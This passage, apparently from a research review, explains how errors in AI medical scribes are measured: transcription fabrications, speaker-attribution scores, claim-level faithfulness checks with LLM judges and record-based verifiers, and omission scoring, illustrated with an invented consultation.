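| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with phrase list and examples | Yes | 58.7% |
| Decoder state at every step | No | 62.1% |
| Combined text measures | Yes | 62.8% |
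| Combined text measures plus decoder state | Yes | 68.3% |

A detector that needs a reference transcript can help a developer choose between recognisers, but it can't be used in a clinic, where no such transcript exists. Only someone who runs the recogniser can read its internal state, so a hospital that buys an AI scribe would depend on the vendor for any detector that uses that state.

Even then, most alarms might be false. The precision, recall and accuracy that Jasiński and colleagues report for their every-step detector imply that it wrongly flags about 9% of segments without fabrications. About 15% of the test transcripts contained a fabrication, and 58% of the detector's flags were correct. If only 1.5% contained one and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 10% of its flags would be correct. The detector might raise fewer false alarms on easier audio, but nobody has measured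 this on consultations.

The length of a fabrication also affects whether it is detected. Jasiński and colleagues compared a text classifier, an LLM and an internal-state detector on the same fabrications. All three caught the same 39%, mostly inventions of several words, and all three missed another 12%, almost always single words such as "was" or "the", which only someone listening to the recording could tell from real ones.

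## Measuring who said what

Word error rate (WER) does not measure whether speaker labels are correct. In the invented consultation, the patient says twelve words about lisinopril and chest pain, and the daughter says six, "I had bowel cancer at forty". If the recogniser gets all eighteen words right but the software labels them all as the patient's, WER is zero. Researchers use other scores for the labels, and each misses something different.

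### Three scores for speaker labels

*Diarization error rate* (DER) measures time and ignores words. It compares the software's timeline of who spoke when with a reference timeline:

DER = (missed speech + false speech + confused speakers) / total speaking time in the reference

Missed speech is time when someone spoke but the software registered nobody. False speech is time when the software registered a speaker but nobody spoke. Confused speakers means time credited to the wrong person. If the patient talks for four seconds and the daughter for two, and the software gives all six seconds to the patient, the diarization error rate (DER) is 2/6, or 33%. Evaluators often leave a short margin, called a collar, unscored around the start and end of each utterance because those points are hard to fix exactly.

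Crediting a short answer to the wrong person barely affects a time-based score such as DER. In an example from *Iterative LLM-based improvement for French Clinical Interview Transcription and Speaker Diarization* (Marie, Bertin and colleagues, 2026), an anaesthetist asks about thyroid problems and the patient answers "non", but the software credits the answer to the anaesthetist. By the transcript's timestamps, the "non" lasted 0.08 seconds, so the mistake adds almost nothing to DER, and a collar of a tenth of a second would hide it completely. *Once more Diarization* (2024) points out that DER also misses some confusion between people who talk at once. If the patient and daughter speak together and the software swaps their words, the timeline still correctly shows both speaking.

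*Word-level speaker error*, which most papers call word diarization error rate, needs no timings. A program aligns the machine transcript with the reference, as it does for WER, and checks the speaker label on each aligned word. El Shafey, Soltau and Shafran (2019), in *Joint Speech Recognition and Speaker Diarization via Sequence Transduction*, define it as:

word-level speaker error = (correct words with the wrong speaker + substituted words with the wrong speaker) / (correct words + substituted words)

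In the example this is 6/18, or 33%. The score excludes missing and extra words, because each appears in only one of the two transcripts and so has no second label to compare. El Shafey and colleagues therefore say the score must always appear alongside WER.

*Concatenated minimum-permutation WER* (cpWER) combines word errors and speaker errors. *CHiME-6 Challenge* (2020) used it for a competition on recordings of four people talking at home. The scorer joins everything each person said in the reference, and everything the software credited to each label. It then tries every way of matching labels to people and keeps the one with the fewest word errors. In the example, the best match pairs the software's only label with the patient. The patient's text then has six extra words and the daughter's text lacks six, so cpWER is (6 + 6)/18, or 67%. A word credited to the wrong person usually counts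 twice, as an insertion and as a deletion.

The scores differ more on other errors in the same eighteen words, again assuming the patient speaks for four seconds and the daughter for two.

| Machine transcript | WER | DER | Word-level speaker error | cpWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter's sentence credited to the patient | 0% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Daughter's sentence missing | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
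| Patient's and daughter's labels swapped throughout | 0% | 0% | 100%, or 0% if the scorer matches labels first | 0% |

The last row follows from the matching step, which DER also uses. Matching is fair when the labels are arbitrary, such as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2". But an AI scribe has to identify which voice is the patient's, and a complete swap would ruin the note. El Shafey and colleagues' system assigned the doctor and patient roles directly. In its worst transcripts, it usually detected speaker changes, but once it swapped the roles, they stayed swapped for long stretches.

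None of these scores shows that a cancer is now in the wrong person's medical history. If the daughter had said "I parked the car out front", which is also six words, every figure in the first row would be the same.

A high cpWER also doesn't show whether the software misheard the words or gave them to the wrong speaker. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate how much of the error comes from wrong speaker labels. The method moves each segment of the machine transcript to whichever speaker gives the lowest error, then calculates the score again. The drop is roughly the error caused by wrong labels. In the example, cpWER would fall from 67% to zero if the software had kept the daughter's sentence as a separate segment. If it had run both people's words into one segment,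 no relabelling would help, and the method would wrongly attribute none of the error to the labels. The team describes the result as a rough estimate and warns against using it to rank systems.

cpWER ignores timing as well. In one recording that von Neumann and colleagues examined, the software had placed words in the wrong stretches of speech. Its cpWER was 38.2%, but a stricter version, which matches words only if they occur at about the same time, gave 51.0%. For a doctor's note the order of events may matter less than it does in a transcript of a meeting, but a "yes" that moves to the next question could still change the patient's history.

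### Results from consultations

El Shafey and colleagues at Google tested their system on 404 of about 100,000 recorded consultations between doctors and patients. A conventional method, which separated the voices by sound alone and then matched them to the words, credited 15.8% of aligned words to the wrong speaker. Their model reduced this to 2.2%. It produced the words and the role labels together, so it could also use what people said to tell them apart, since doctors tend to ask the questions.

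That figure doesn't count errors like labeling the daughter's words as the patient's. In the few consultations with other people present, El Shafey and colleagues counted nurses as doctors and family caregivers as patients. Under that rule, the patient's label is correct for the daughter's "I had bowel cancer at forty," so the invented transcript has a word-level speaker error of zero.

Marie and colleagues studied 28 real French conversations, about twelve hours of speech. Ten were consultations before awake brain surgery, with two to four speakers who sometimes included a relative, and 18 were follow-up telephone calls after suicide attempts. Using Whisper and a widely used diarization program, they report a "word diarization error rate" of 43% for the consultations and 42% for the calls. These figures are not comparable with El Shafey and colleagues' 2.2% because Marie and colleagues define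 the rate differently, as WER plus the share of words that the software recognised correctly but credited to the wrong speaker. WER makes up most of each total, at 33% for the consultations and 30% for the calls. The reference transcripts keep every hesitation and false start, which makes WER high.

Attributing words to the wrong speaker added 10 points to the error rate in the consultations and 12 in the calls. That is between 10% and 18% of the correctly recognised words, depending on how many of the word errors were insertions, so the system was probably closer to the conventional method of 2019 than to the model that beat it. Marie and colleagues also report a diarisation error rate (DER) of 25% for the consultations and 28% for the calls. They warn against relying on it because nobody had marked by hand when each person spoke, and the reference timings came from the software they were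 testing.

They then had a language model reread the transcripts and correct the speaker labels based on what was said. After three passes, the points that came from wrong speakers fell from 12.4 to 9.6 in the telephone calls. In the surgical consultations, where relatives could be present, they rose from 10.4 to 11.1, a change small enough to be due to chance. The best current language models are stronger than the one used, Qwen3-Next-80B, and might do better.

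In Nolan and Burke's simulated consultations, most of the mistakes about who was speaking happened while only one person was talking. The student and the actor talked over each other 17 times on average, but these overlaps accounted for only 16% of the words credited to the wrong speaker. On average, about 15 of the roughly 206 turns in a consultation contained an error, and five of those errors changed the meaning.

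Their pilot test also shows that the best recogniser is not always the best at separating speakers. On two recordings, they compared three products:

| Product | Word error rate | Words credited to the wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| AssemblyAI | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| Otter.ai | 18.5% | 8.9% |

Nolan and Burke chose NotebookLM because they cared most about the accuracy of the words. A clinic where relatives often attend might reasonably choose the other product, though two recordings are too few to show which is better.

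Fewer tests include a third speaker. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, played simulated consultations to six commercial scribes and added other voices, as if a caregiver were in the room. They rated four scribes "good" at handling three or more speakers, a grade that allowed minor attribution errors, and none "excellent". The other two often failed to tell more than two speakers apart, and their notes attributed the third person's statements to the patient. One of those two earned "excellent" for both its transcripts and its notes in the study's general accuracy test, so a high rating there does not rule out errors when a family member joins the consultation.

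In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians report the same faults in real use. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy orders from when a nurse came in about a different patient. Correct speaker labels alone would not have prevented the second error, because the software also had to recognize that the nurse was talking about someone else. Interpreters create a similar problem. If an interpreter says "I have a burning throat", the correct label for the voice is "interpreter", but the symptom belongs to the patient. Rabotin and colleagues suggest that the risk of misattribution may be higher in consultations with interpreters, though they did not measure it.

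### Accents, manner and speech impairments

Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested whether an AI scribe's accuracy depends on how people speak. Actors played patients with five personality types in simulated primary-care consultations, and the researchers compared one scribe's notes with human-checked transcripts. Most errors were omissions. The median number of errors per note ranged from 1.5 for conscientious patients to 3.5 for extraverted ones, but the differences between personalities were not statistically significant. Each personality appeared in only four consultations, according to *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, a trade-press account of the paper, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

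The accent test was larger, with 70 consultations, and also found no significant difference, whether the doctor or the patient had the accent. Most of the voices were synthetic and followed a corrected script turn by turn, which removes the interruptions and overlaps of real conversation. The result is reassuring about accents in clean audio but is weak evidence about noisy rooms. *Accents Still Confuse AI* describes accents as a cause of systematic errors in medical transcription, so Draper and colleagues' finding may not extend to other speech recognisers.

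The scribe transcribed recordings of people with cleft palate or vowel disorders almost perfectly, but it recognised far fewer words from people with phonological impairment, who change or leave out speech sounds in regular patterns. Because these recordings were not medical, Draper and colleagues scored only the transcripts and could not say how the errors would have affected a note.

The study cannot show how often the scribe confused speakers. Its consultations had two speakers, and it sorted errors into omissions, factual inaccuracies and hallucinations. Recording a relative's illness as the patient's would presumably have counted as a factual inaccuracy, as would a wrong dose. Draper and colleagues call for further tests on real recordings with several speakers.

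### When the labels are right and the note is wrong

A language model can also assign a fact to the wrong person when it summarises a transcript that labels every speaker correctly. The scribe in Fox and colleagues' study that attributed a grandmother's cancer to the mother may have made this kind of error. DER, word-level speaker error and cpWER cannot detect it because they evaluate only the transcript.

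Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, looked for such errors in summaries of 192 typed chats between a person and an AI assistant. Every turn was labelled with the correct speaker, so any speaker error came from the summarising model, Llama 3.3 70B. Two annotators checked each summary. Five of the error types concern speakers and turns. Ramnath and colleagues also gave four LLM judges definitions and examples of the errors, asked them to find the errors, and scored them by *balanced accuracy*. This is the average of the share of faulty summaries that the judge flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes, so guessing gives about 50%.

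| Error type | What the summary does | Share of summaries | Judges' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | Swaps the speakers or refers to the wrong one | 24% had this, wrong turn sequence or both | 59–73% |
| Wrong turn sequence | Puts the turns in the wrong order | (included above) | 54–78% |
| Missed turn | Leaves out a whole turn | 29.7% | 55–83% |
| Viewpoint distortion | States as fact what somebody only said | 20.8% | 52–78% |
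| Speaker identity bias | Assumes a speaker's gender, race or similar | 0% | Not tested, as there were no cases |

In one example of misattribution, a person calls a recipe "very yummy" and the summary credits the opinion to the assistant. The 24% rate is high for conversations in which two participants take turns, although a better summariser would probably make fewer errors. A family consultation has more people for a model to confuse, but the study doesn't show how much that raises the rate. The absence of identity bias is also hard to generalise, because the speakers were called only "Human" and "Assistant". Ramnath and colleagues did find this bias in another collection of conversations.

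What counts as viewpoint distortion depends heavily on the review standard. Under a strict standard, "patient has no allergies" would count, while "patient reports no allergies" would not. Ramnath and colleagues consider the error subjective, and harmless in casual summaries but serious where the stakes are high. Many clinical notes have a separate section for what the patient reported, so a strict reviewer who ignored the section headings would flag many ordinary notes. The distinction still matters when a patient who takes 20 mg of lisinopril says 10 mg, because "reports taking 10 mg" is true and "takes 10 mg" is false.

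Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.9% on speaker misattribution, GPT-5 70.8%, Llama 3.1 70B 69.7% and Qwen2.5 32B 58.7%. If one summary in ten contained a misattribution, and a judge caught 73% of those but wrongly flagged 27% of the rest, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger judges now exist.

Those judges also read conversations with correct speaker labels. Even a perfect judge would accept the claim that the patient had bowel cancer if it read a machine transcript that labelled the daughter's sentence as the patient's.

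## Automatic checks of whether a summary is supported

A conversation has more or less one correct transcript but many acceptable summaries, so nobody can score a summary by counting its differences from a single right answer. For years, researchers scored summaries by how closely they resembled one written by a person, but a false summary can resemble that one very closely.

ROUGE, the best-known score of this kind, counts the words a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Researchers usually report each as an F1 score from 0 to 1. For example, the reference for one line of the invented consultation might be "Patient has no chest pain".

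| Machine summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has chest pain | No | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Patient denies any chest pain | Yes | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The false summary scores higher on all three because it loses only one word of the reference.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model gives each word an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The program matches each word to its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. This gives some credit for "denies" in place of "no", but the sentence that lost its "no" still has a close match for every remaining word. Two drugs of the same type, or two doses of one drug, also tend to get similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional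 Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that scores based on similarity correlate poorly with people's judgements.

### Entailment and question answering

Later methods compared the summary with its source instead of with a reference summary. An entailment model takes two texts and classifies the first as supporting the second, contradicting it or doing neither. For example, "I take ten milligrams of lisinopril" supports "The patient takes lisinopril". Early entailment models were trained on pairs of single sentences and did badly on long documents. SummaC, which Philippe Laban and colleagues published in 2022, therefore splits both texts into sentences and scores each summary sentence against each source sentence. Its simplest version takes the best score for each summary sentence and averages these to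 score the whole summary.

QuestEval (2021) and QAFactEval (2022) check summaries by generating and answering questions. A program picks a phrase from the summary, such as "10 mg", and writes a question with that phrase as the answer, such as "How much lisinopril does the patient take?" Another model answers the question from the source alone. If its answer matches the phrase, the phrase counts as supported. QuestEval also writes questions from the source and looks for the answers in the summary, which roughly measures how much of the source the summary covers.

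Large language models now do both jobs, with the same entailment question given to them as an instruction. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) found that RoBERTa, an older model of the kind used for entailment, was consistently worse than GPT-4o at deciding whether one clinical text supports another.

### Splitting a summary into claims

A sentence can be half right, so FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into *atomic claims*, each stating one fact, and checks each against a trusted source. The score is the *claim precision*:

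claim precision = claims that the source supports / all claims in the summary

The invented note's claim precision is 50%, because the conversation supports three of its six claims. The note omits the advice to call the same day, but this does not lower the score. Deleting the three wrong claims would raise the score to 100%, and so would deleting every claim except the one about lisinopril.

Claim precision also depends on how the text is split into claims. If the program turns "lisinopril 10 mg" into one claim about the drug and another about the dose, the same note scores 4/7, or 57%. Munnangi and colleagues had four LLMs split 2,168 hospital notes and found that some produced 2.6 times as many claims per sentence as others. Splitting a note into more claims did not mean covering it better, and the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, left out important details and invented others.

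Splitting a summary into separate claims can also produce claims that make no sense. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital summary that listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. The program that split it paired tests with conditions and produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes.

Newer models rarely invent claims when they split a summary. Zhou and colleagues split 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million claims, and a vote among three other LLMs rejected only 0.22% of the claims as unsupported by the summary they came from. Researchers still have to choose how finely to split, so claim precision figures are comparable only if the same method produced the claims.

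### LLM judges

The simplest LLM judges rate a whole summary at once. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in health care, describes one that took 22 seconds to rate a summary of a patient's records. Doctors took about ten minutes and gave similar ratings. But a single rating doesn't show which statement is wrong, and Zhou and colleagues call such judges coarse and unstable. Many recent evaluations therefore use LLMs within the claim method, with one model splitting the summary into claims and another checking each one.

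A check can also combine the verdicts of several models. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, five LLMs checked claims in summaries of cancer research. Their combined verdicts agreed best with human experts, at a kappa of 0.67, when a claim needed four of the five models to accept it. The experts agreed less with each other, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.43, so the human standard was uncertain too. Each source was a paper's title and abstract, which is much easier to check against than a conversation.

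The methods would probably treat the three false statements in the invented note as follows.

| Method | "Chest clear on examination" | Bowel cancer in the patient's history | "ECG done" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, sentence by sentence | Caught, because no sentence supports it | Probably missed, because "I had bowel cancer at forty" fits and does not show who "I" is | Probably caught, because booking a test does not mean it has happened |
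| Question answering | Caught, because the conversation has no answer to "What was clear?" | Caught by "Who had bowel cancer?" but missed by "What illness did the patient have?" | Probably missed, because "What test did the patient have?" gets the answer "ECG" |
| Claims checked one by one | Caught | Caught if the checker can see who was speaking | Caught if the split claim keeps the word "done" |

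An LLM judge that reads the whole conversation with correct speaker labels has the information it needs to catch the three errors. Whether it catches them depends on the model and its instructions.

### Why conversations are harder to check than documents

A written article usually states a fact in one place, but a conversation may spread it over several turns. In a consultation, the doctor may ask "No allergies, then?" and the patient may answer "mm-hm". A method that compares single sentences finds no support for "no allergies" in either turn, and the speech recogniser may also have dropped the "mm-hm". Pronouns cause similar trouble, since the "she" in "she had it at forty" could be the daughter, a sister or a grandmother.

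People also withdraw or correct what they have said. In Fox and colleagues' thumb splint case, a checker that stopped at the clinician's proposal would find support for a splint and miss the withdrawal immediately afterwards. If a patient says ten milligrams and five minutes later corrects it to twenty, the transcript contains support for both doses.

Reasonable inferences are the hardest cases to classify. For example, a patient may say they take lisinopril, and the note may list high blood pressure even though nobody mentioned it. Most doctors would assume the same, but they would sometimes be wrong, because lisinopril also treats heart failure. An automatic checker will count the entry as fabricated or supported depending on the review standard in its instructions.

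*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that addresses some of these problems. It evaluates a chatbot's replies rather than summaries, but it has to handle the same features of conversation. When it splits a reply into claims, it uses the earlier turns to replace pronouns with what they refer to. It then checks each claim against a reference document and a running list of claims from earlier turns. It sorts unsupported claims into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, opinion or personal experience, and admissions of not knowing. When Lewis and colleagues instead split replies sentence by sentence, as FActScore originally did, FActScore's accuracy on one dataset fell by 11.4% with a DeepSeek model and 4.4% with GPT-4o.

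Three linguistics students then labelled 888 claims from 227 chatbot replies in four existing datasets. They agreed well with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (which, like kappa, corrects for chance). But they disagreed with the datasets' original labels on 60 replies, rejecting 52 that the original annotators had accepted. Of those 52, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims and 18 contained opinions or uncertain statements. Lewis and colleagues think reading claim by claim may make people look more carefully, though different instructions could also explain the gap. Either way, researchers who score a detector against the original labels would count some of its correct alarms as errors.

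### How well LLM judges find errors in dialogue summaries

Ramnath and colleagues designed DIAL-SUMMER, their framework for checking dialogue summaries, around how summarising changes a conversation. Statements scattered over many turns become a few sentences, and "I" and "you" become "the patient" and "the doctor". The framework has five error types for speakers and turns, and five for what people said within a turn.

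| Error type | What the summary does | Judges' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong linking | Joins details from the conversation that don't belong together | 53–69% |
| Changed meaning | Alters a word or phrase so that the meaning changes | 48–55% |
| Extrinsic conversation | Reports something that nobody said | 50–65% |
| Extrinsic context | Adds an outside explanation or a reason of its own | 64–73% |
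| Missed conversation | Leaves out any detail at all | Not tested |

Of the 192 summaries, 70.3% contained at least one hallucination, which Ramnath and colleagues define as any error other than an omission or viewpoint distortion. The rate is high partly because of a strict review standard, under which "probably because they were hungry" is an error if the person gave no reason for wanting a recipe.

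In this scheme, the chest examination in the invented note is extrinsic conversation, and recording the planned ECG as done is a changed meaning. The judges were little better than chance at finding changed meanings. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerated changes that the annotators did not, so different standards may explain part of the low score. A judge might well be better at catching a planned ECG recorded as done than a slight exaggeration.

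Ramnath and colleagues also tested whether a detailed definition of hallucination helps models detect it. With a two-part definition (the sentence contradicts the dialogue or adds to it), GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 66% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 65%. With DIAL-SUMMER's list of error types, they scored 67% and 68%. Qwen2.5 32B also improved by about three points, but Llama 3.1 70B got worse by about the same amount. The detailed definition helped only slightly, and scores like these are a reason to test any judge on known errors before relying on it.

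The position of the errors may be more useful to a person checking notes. Invented content was mostly at the end of the summary, where the summariser tended to add a closing comment. Omitted turns mostly came from the middle of the conversation.

### A comparison of 28 models

Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in June 2026. They collected 1,800 English conversations, 300 each from everyday chat, media interviews, screenplays, customer service, health care and meetings. The health care conversations came from three existing collections of medical dialogues, including PriMock57. They gave every conversation to each of 28 LLMs with the instruction "Summarize the above conversation", which produced 50,400 summaries.

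Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to split the summaries into claims and check each against the conversation. To measure coverage, the model also compared the summaries with lists of key facts that Gemini 3 Pro had drawn up and people had partly reviewed. The checking models were separate from the 28 under test. The share of supported claims is reported as faithfulness, and subtracting it from 100% gives the share of unsupported claims.

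| Conversations | Unsupported claims, best model | Unsupported claims, worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Health care | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Everyday chat | 6.1% | 11.3% |
| All six kinds | 3.6% | 9.0% |

GPT-5 had the lowest overall rate of unsupported claims, and GLM-Z1-9B, a small model, had the highest. Summaries averaged about 22 claims, so even GPT-5's rate means nearly one unsupported claim in a summary of that length. Everyday chat was the shortest kind of conversation but produced the most unsupported claims. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to chat being informal and open-ended. Most consultations include some talk of that kind.

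Models that reason step by step before answering covered more of the key facts but were no more faithful. Qwen3-235B made unsupported claims at a rate of 6.1% with reasoning and 4.7% without. GPT-5 was statistically indistinguishable from the older GPT-4o, which does not reason step by step. All 28 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be too high for current models. They may also be too low for AI scribes, because the models worked from written transcripts and the medical conversations had two speakers on average.

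The study also ran the same checker three times on 8,400 summaries. The results were nearly identical for coverage (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98) and slightly less consistent for faithfulness (0.91). Replacing the checker with GLM-4.7 or Kimi K2 left the ranking of the models much the same. Six graduate students labelled a sample of 120 summaries so that the checkers could be compared with people. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a balanced accuracy of 87.1% in deciding whether the conversation supported a claim, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o, previously the best judge.

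The checker's balanced accuracy of 87.1% means that the share of unsupported claims it caught and the share of sound claims it passed add up to 174.2%. It rejected only about 5% of all claims in the full study, so it must have passed at least about 95% of the sound ones. If the labelled sample was typical, it therefore caught only 74% to 79% of the unsupported claims. Some of its rejections will also have been mistaken, so the true error rates could be higher or lower than the reported ones. The ranking of strong and weak models is more reliable than the percentages, and differences of a few tenths of a point between models mean little.

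### Checking against the patient's record

VeriFact, the system from Chung and colleagues at Stanford, uses the patient's medical record as the source instead of a conversation. It splits a text about the patient into statements and does the same to every note in the record, keeping each note's date and type. For each statement, a search program retrieves the most relevant facts from the record, up to 50 of them. An LLM judge then labels the statement and gives a reason:

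- "Supported" means that the record fully backs it.
- "Not Supported" means that the record contradicts it or backs only part of it.
- "Not Addressed" means that the record doesn't mention it.

In one example, a summary stated that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The record showed that doctors had inserted the tube for a procedure, and the judge marked the statement "Not Supported".

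The test used summaries of hospital stays for 100 intensive care patients. Doctors had written half of the summaries, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the other half from the patients' notes. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling the statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the standard. In the 2025 preprint, the best version of VeriFact agreed with that standard on 92.7% of sentences in the LLM-written summaries. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives the published study's figure as 93.2%, compared with 88.5% for the highest agreement among clinicians. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the final dataset, released in August, contains 13,070 statements and the verdicts of judges from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

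The comparison with clinicians overstates VeriFact's advantage. The clinicians' 88.5% agreement is for single claims, on which the preprint reports 88.8% for VeriFact. The gap is larger on whole sentences, where the clinicians agreed 84.7% of the time. But the clinicians' figures measure agreement with each other, while VeriFact's measure agreement with a majority vote, which smooths out individual mistakes. An individual clinician would probably also score higher against the vote.

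High overall agreement is also weak evidence that a checker can detect errors, because most statements in the LLM-written summaries were supported and a checker that accepted everything would have done well too. Where at least one clinician had chosen "Not Supported", agreement among the clinicians fell to between 31% and 34%. Agreement is one third when one clinician objects and the other two agree with each other, so lone objections were probably common. VeriFact also struggled to identify unsupported statements. In the LLM-written summaries, one of its best versions never labelled a sentence "Not Addressed", the label that fits purely invented content.

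Agreement on the doctors' own summaries was lower, at about 79% even after Chung and colleagues merged the two negative labels. The doctors knew things that were not in the available notes. An AI scribe's note has the same problem because it is meant to record new information. In the invented consultation, "no chest pain" might be labelled "Not Addressed" because the patient has only just said it. "Chest clear on examination" might pass if an earlier visit produced the same finding. VeriFact gives the judge the date of each fact, but results were about as good whether the facts were in order of relevance or time, and Chung and colleagues conclude that the judge made little use of timing.

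The record does help catch errors that a check against the conversation would miss. If a patient misremembers a lisinopril dose as 10 mg and the record lists 20 mg, VeriFact can flag the 10 mg in the summary. Records contain mistakes too, and VeriFact treats an old error as true even if a later note corrects it. Like other claim checkers, it cannot find omissions.

### Scores for clinical notes

Evaluations of AI scribes often compare the AI's note with one written by a clinician. Suppose the doctor's own note on the invented consultation lists lisinopril 10 mg, no chest pain, the daughter's bowel cancer, the plan for an ECG and the advice to call the same day if the dizziness worsens. It also records a blood pressure of 150/90, which the doctor measured but did not say aloud. It leaves out allergies because nothing has changed.

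*MedCon*, which *ACI-BENCH* (2023) introduced along with a collection of simulated consultations, measures the overlap of medical concepts. A program looks up the words of both notes in the Unified Medical Language System, a large catalogue of medical terms, and calculates an F1 score from the two sets of concepts. It counts only some categories, including drugs, disorders, anatomy and physiology. If the program recognises the obvious terms, the two notes give:

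- Doctor's note: lisinopril, chest pain, bowel cancer, dizziness, blood pressure
- AI note: lisinopril, chest pain, allergy, bowel cancer, chest

Three of the five concepts in each note match, so MedCon is 0.60. The bowel cancer counts as a match although the AI note attributes it to the wrong person. The ECG is not counted because MedCon excludes procedures. The score would be the same if the AI note had recorded chest pain instead of no chest pain.

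Munnangi and colleagues developed FactEHR to test how well LLMs split written hospital notes into claims. It checks whether the note supports each claim and whether the claims together support each sentence of the note. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, use it to compare an AI note with a clinician's. They first discard any claim not supported by the note it came from, which removes splitting errors. Precision is the share of the AI note's remaining claims that the clinician's note supports, and recall is the share of the clinician's remaining claims that the AI note supports.

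Comparing the AI note with the doctor's note catches the misattributed cancer and the ECG, but gaps in the doctor's note can make correct claims count as errors. The doctor's note supports only two of the AI note's six claims, so precision is 33%. The conversation also supports a third, "no allergies", which counts as an error because the doctor didn't write it down. Recall is also 33%, and the blood pressure counts as an omission although nobody said it aloud.

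The size of this bias depends on how much the clinician writes. Hossain and colleagues studied 45 rehabilitation sessions in which the therapist's note had about one word for every thirteen spoken. The ACI-BENCH notes have about one for every two and a half. A thorough and accurate AI note would therefore lose more precision on the therapy sessions. MedCon also gives low scores there because the procedures and activities it ignores make up most of a therapy note.

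Hossain and colleagues had five LLM judges vote on whether the transcript supported each claim in the therapist's note, then calculated recall separately for supported and unsupported claims. This separates what the AI omitted from what was never in the transcript. In the invented consultation, the blood pressure would no longer count as an omission. The AI note would still get no credit for "no allergies", because that requires checking the AI note's own claims against the transcript.

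## Detecting what a summary leaves out

An omission is hard to detect because nothing in the summary points to it. If a note leaves out the advice to call the same day, checking each claim in the note won't reveal the gap. To find it, a checker has to start from the conversation, list what the note should contain, and look for each item. Two careful doctors could write different lists, because a good note leaves out most of what people say.

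Coverage also depends on what counts as recording a fact, as the six facts from the invented consultation show:

| Fact | In the note | Recorded correctly | Mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient takes lisinopril 10 mg | Lisinopril 10 mg | Yes | Yes |
| Patient has no chest pain | No chest pain | Yes | Yes |
| Patient has no allergies | No allergies | Yes | Yes |
| Daughter had bowel cancer at forty | Patient had bowel cancer | No | Yes |
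| Doctor will book an ECG | ECG done | No | Yes |
| Patient should call the same day if dizziness worsens | (nothing) | No | No |

The note records three of the six facts correctly, distorts two and omits one, so its coverage, the share recorded correctly, is 50%. Under a looser rule that counts a fact as covered if the note mentions its subject, coverage would be 5/6, or 83%. Neither figure reflects the invented chest examination, because adding text to a note cannot lower its coverage. A note that left out the cancer and the ECG would also score 50% under the strict rule, although it would be safer than one that wrongly records that the patient has had cancer.

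### Weighting the missing facts

Some omissions matter much more than others. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, built a score that takes this into account, with GPT-4 doing each step:

1. List the facts in the conversation.
2. Mark each fact that the summary leaves out, wholly or partly.
3. Draw up a list of possible diagnoses and grade each fact as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).
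4. Group together the facts that point to the same underlying problem, for or against each diagnosis.
5. Add up the points for the omitted facts.

The grouping in step 4 protects unusual clues. If a patient has a fever, chills and a headache, a note that drops one of them still suggests an infection. But if eating iceberg lettuce is the only sign of listeria, a note without it hides that possibility. A fact in a group of four therefore gets 1/4 of a point and a fact on its own gets a full point, and the score uses this figure if it is higher than the fact's grade:

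omission score = sum over omitted facts of max(grade, 1 / size of the fact's smallest group)

In one example, a woman with heart failure complained of tiredness and dizziness. The summary omitted her low haemoglobin (1 point), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), a trip to Vermont (0.1), two cheeseburgers (0.1) and her lack of breathlessness (0.1), for a total of 1.8. The grade for breathlessness looks too low, because it is one of the main signs that heart failure is getting worse and a doctor would want to know that she had none.

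Three doctors reviewed 330 of GPT-4's decisions. They agreed with it 80% of the time on whether the summary had omitted a fact and 89.3% of the time on how important the fact was. The second figure is weaker evidence because the doctors saw GPT-4's grade and only had to accept or change it. MED-OMIT also scores only the patient's history, so in the invented consultation it would not check whether the summary included the ECG or the same-day call.

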